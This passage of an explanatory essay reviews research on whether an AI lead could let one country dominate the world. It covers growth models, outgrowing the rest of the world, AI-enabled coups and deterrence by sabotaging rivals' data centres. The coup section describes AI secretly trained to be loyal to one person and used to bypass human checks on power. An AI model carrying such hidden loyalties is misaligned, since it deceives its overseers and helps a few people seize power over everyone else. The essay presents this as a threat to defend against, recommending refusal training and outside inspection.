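A longer head start made an extreme gap more likely but hardly affected whether the gap closed. In the remaining runs, the gap was still growing after 20 years, but the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

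These percentages depend heavily on the inputs Sytsma chose, and they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew *a* at random from between −0.3 and 0.5, which built something like an intelligence explosion into more than 60% of the runs. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. An economic advantage rarely became overwhelming in the other runs, where only 82 of roughly 1,500, or about 5%, reached a hundredfold gap.

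In Sytsma's model, even with an explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich. A head start of a few months could begin the process, but the leader would have to stay ahead for years. The model leaves out alliances and many other ways countries might respond.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A moderate policy of restricting the leader's chips and slowing its research prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of runs without an explosion, but in only 6% of runs with one. Acting earlier generally worked better. The 68% figure comes from only about 80 runs, and a country five times poorer than its rival might not be able to impose such restrictions.

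### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, considers a more extreme case in which one country comes to produce over 99% of the world's output. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size doesn't change. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, and a larger economy may grow at a faster rate. Davidson illustrates this with an equation:

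output after *t* years = Y ÷ (1 − kYt)

Y is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts with 1.5 times the output of the rest of the world combined. According to the equation, it will have twice the output of the rest of the world once its own has doubled, 6 times once it has grown tenfold, and 51 times once it has grown a hundredfold. Like the standard model of an intelligence explosion, the equation gives infinite output at a particular date, so it could hold only for a while.

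The United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If every country had the new technology, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore thinks a leader would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else. AI might give a leader that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar change would raise the American share to about 70%. But Britain's rise took generations. A country with a six-month lead in AI could rise that far before others caught up only if economic growth was already extraordinarily fast.

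The leader would also depend on imports, especially to make chips. Suddenly cutting off trade might reduce its output to a third. Davidson thinks a country might accept this if its economy could recover within weeks or months. It could also threaten to stop trading to get a better trade deal.

Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that rivals can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to invent each new technology, while others can buy a robot and take it apart. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the leading country, so its AI companies would earn a great deal by helping foreign manufacturers. If they helped German ones, for example, Germany would have the new robots too. The leading country's government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to foreign rivals.

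Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A group of countries might find this easier. The United States and its allies already produce more than half the world's output, and they could extend their controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries.

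A leader could also claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have by far the largest economy. But if each country could claim only a share in proportion to its existing economy, space would only preserve dominance that a leader already had.

### Taking power at home

Davidson also thinks a country might try to outgrow the rest of the world if a small group had seized control of it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could help a group seize control. A coup usually needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and it can fail if they refuse. If AI and robots did their jobs, the plotters would need far fewer people.

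A head of state could replace officials with AI that obeyed only the head of state. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, then let the government and army rely on it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for planning, hacking and persuasion. A short lead matters most in the last case, because opponents with equally good AI could defend themselves. Secretly loyal AI could be dangerous even if it was no better than anyone else's.

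A company that tried to seize power today would face police and soldiers who are still human, competitors with similar AI, and employees who might report the plot. But these checks will weaken if AI replaces the employees and soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, and that they let outsiders inspect it for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems.

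### Attacking before the lead exists

Other countries could try to stop a project before it gave anyone a decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, hope that this threat would discourage countries from racing to dominate the world with AI. They call their idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying and secretly damaging training runs. If that failed, it could attack data centres openly, first by hacking and finally with missiles. The proposal includes making the threats clear in advance and putting data centres far from cities, so that attacks would kill fewer people.

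The threat works only if rivals can tell when to carry it out. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a breakthrough in AI research might not be, because spy satellites can show how large a data centre is but not what its chips are doing. Even METR, with staff inside Anthropic, could estimate only roughly how much the company's research had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably know much less.

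Pimpale warns that sabotage will work only if it comes early, because once the lead is large, the leader will already have trained very capable AI. But early on, a rival has the least evidence that the project is dangerous. A rival might therefore attack too late or attack a harmless project. Pimpale also thinks attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war.

A follower could attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive lead, even if the rival would never have gained one. Suppose the follower's government thinks that a war would do a fifth as much harm as permanent domination by its rival. If an attack were certain to prevent domination, it would look worthwhile whenever the government thought domination was more than 20% likely. The government might believe this because of a false intelligence report, or because the rival's leaders boasted that their AI would be decisive.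 Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action.

Winter-Levy thinks the prospect of nuclear war would deter many governments from taking such risks, since they know what such a war would look like and are much less sure how bad losing an AI race would be. But a frightened government could make war more likely while trying to defend itself. For example, it might give junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons in case hackers cut off its leaders.

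A treaty could reduce the fear, but Pimpale points out that the leader has little reason to sign one if only the follower would benefit. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be unstable anyway, because either side could gain too much by breaking it.

### The monopoly that the United States did not use

The United States did not use its four-year atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. They also did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

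The atomic bomb may have been a smaller advantage than superintelligence would be. The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946 and had to deliver them by plane, while the Soviet Union had a large army in Europe that could have struck back at American allies. Having bombs did not make it easier to invent better ones, whereas a lead in AI might keep growing. If AI let a country disarm its rival by hacking, without killing many people, its leaders would have fewer moral reasons to hold back.

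But an AI leader would also face the danger of nuclear retaliation, which the United States did not face in 1945 because no other country had nuclear weapons. Russia and China could now retaliate against an American attack with theirs.

American leaders also thought they had plenty of time. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A government that expected to lose its advantage within six months would have much less time to decide whether to use it.
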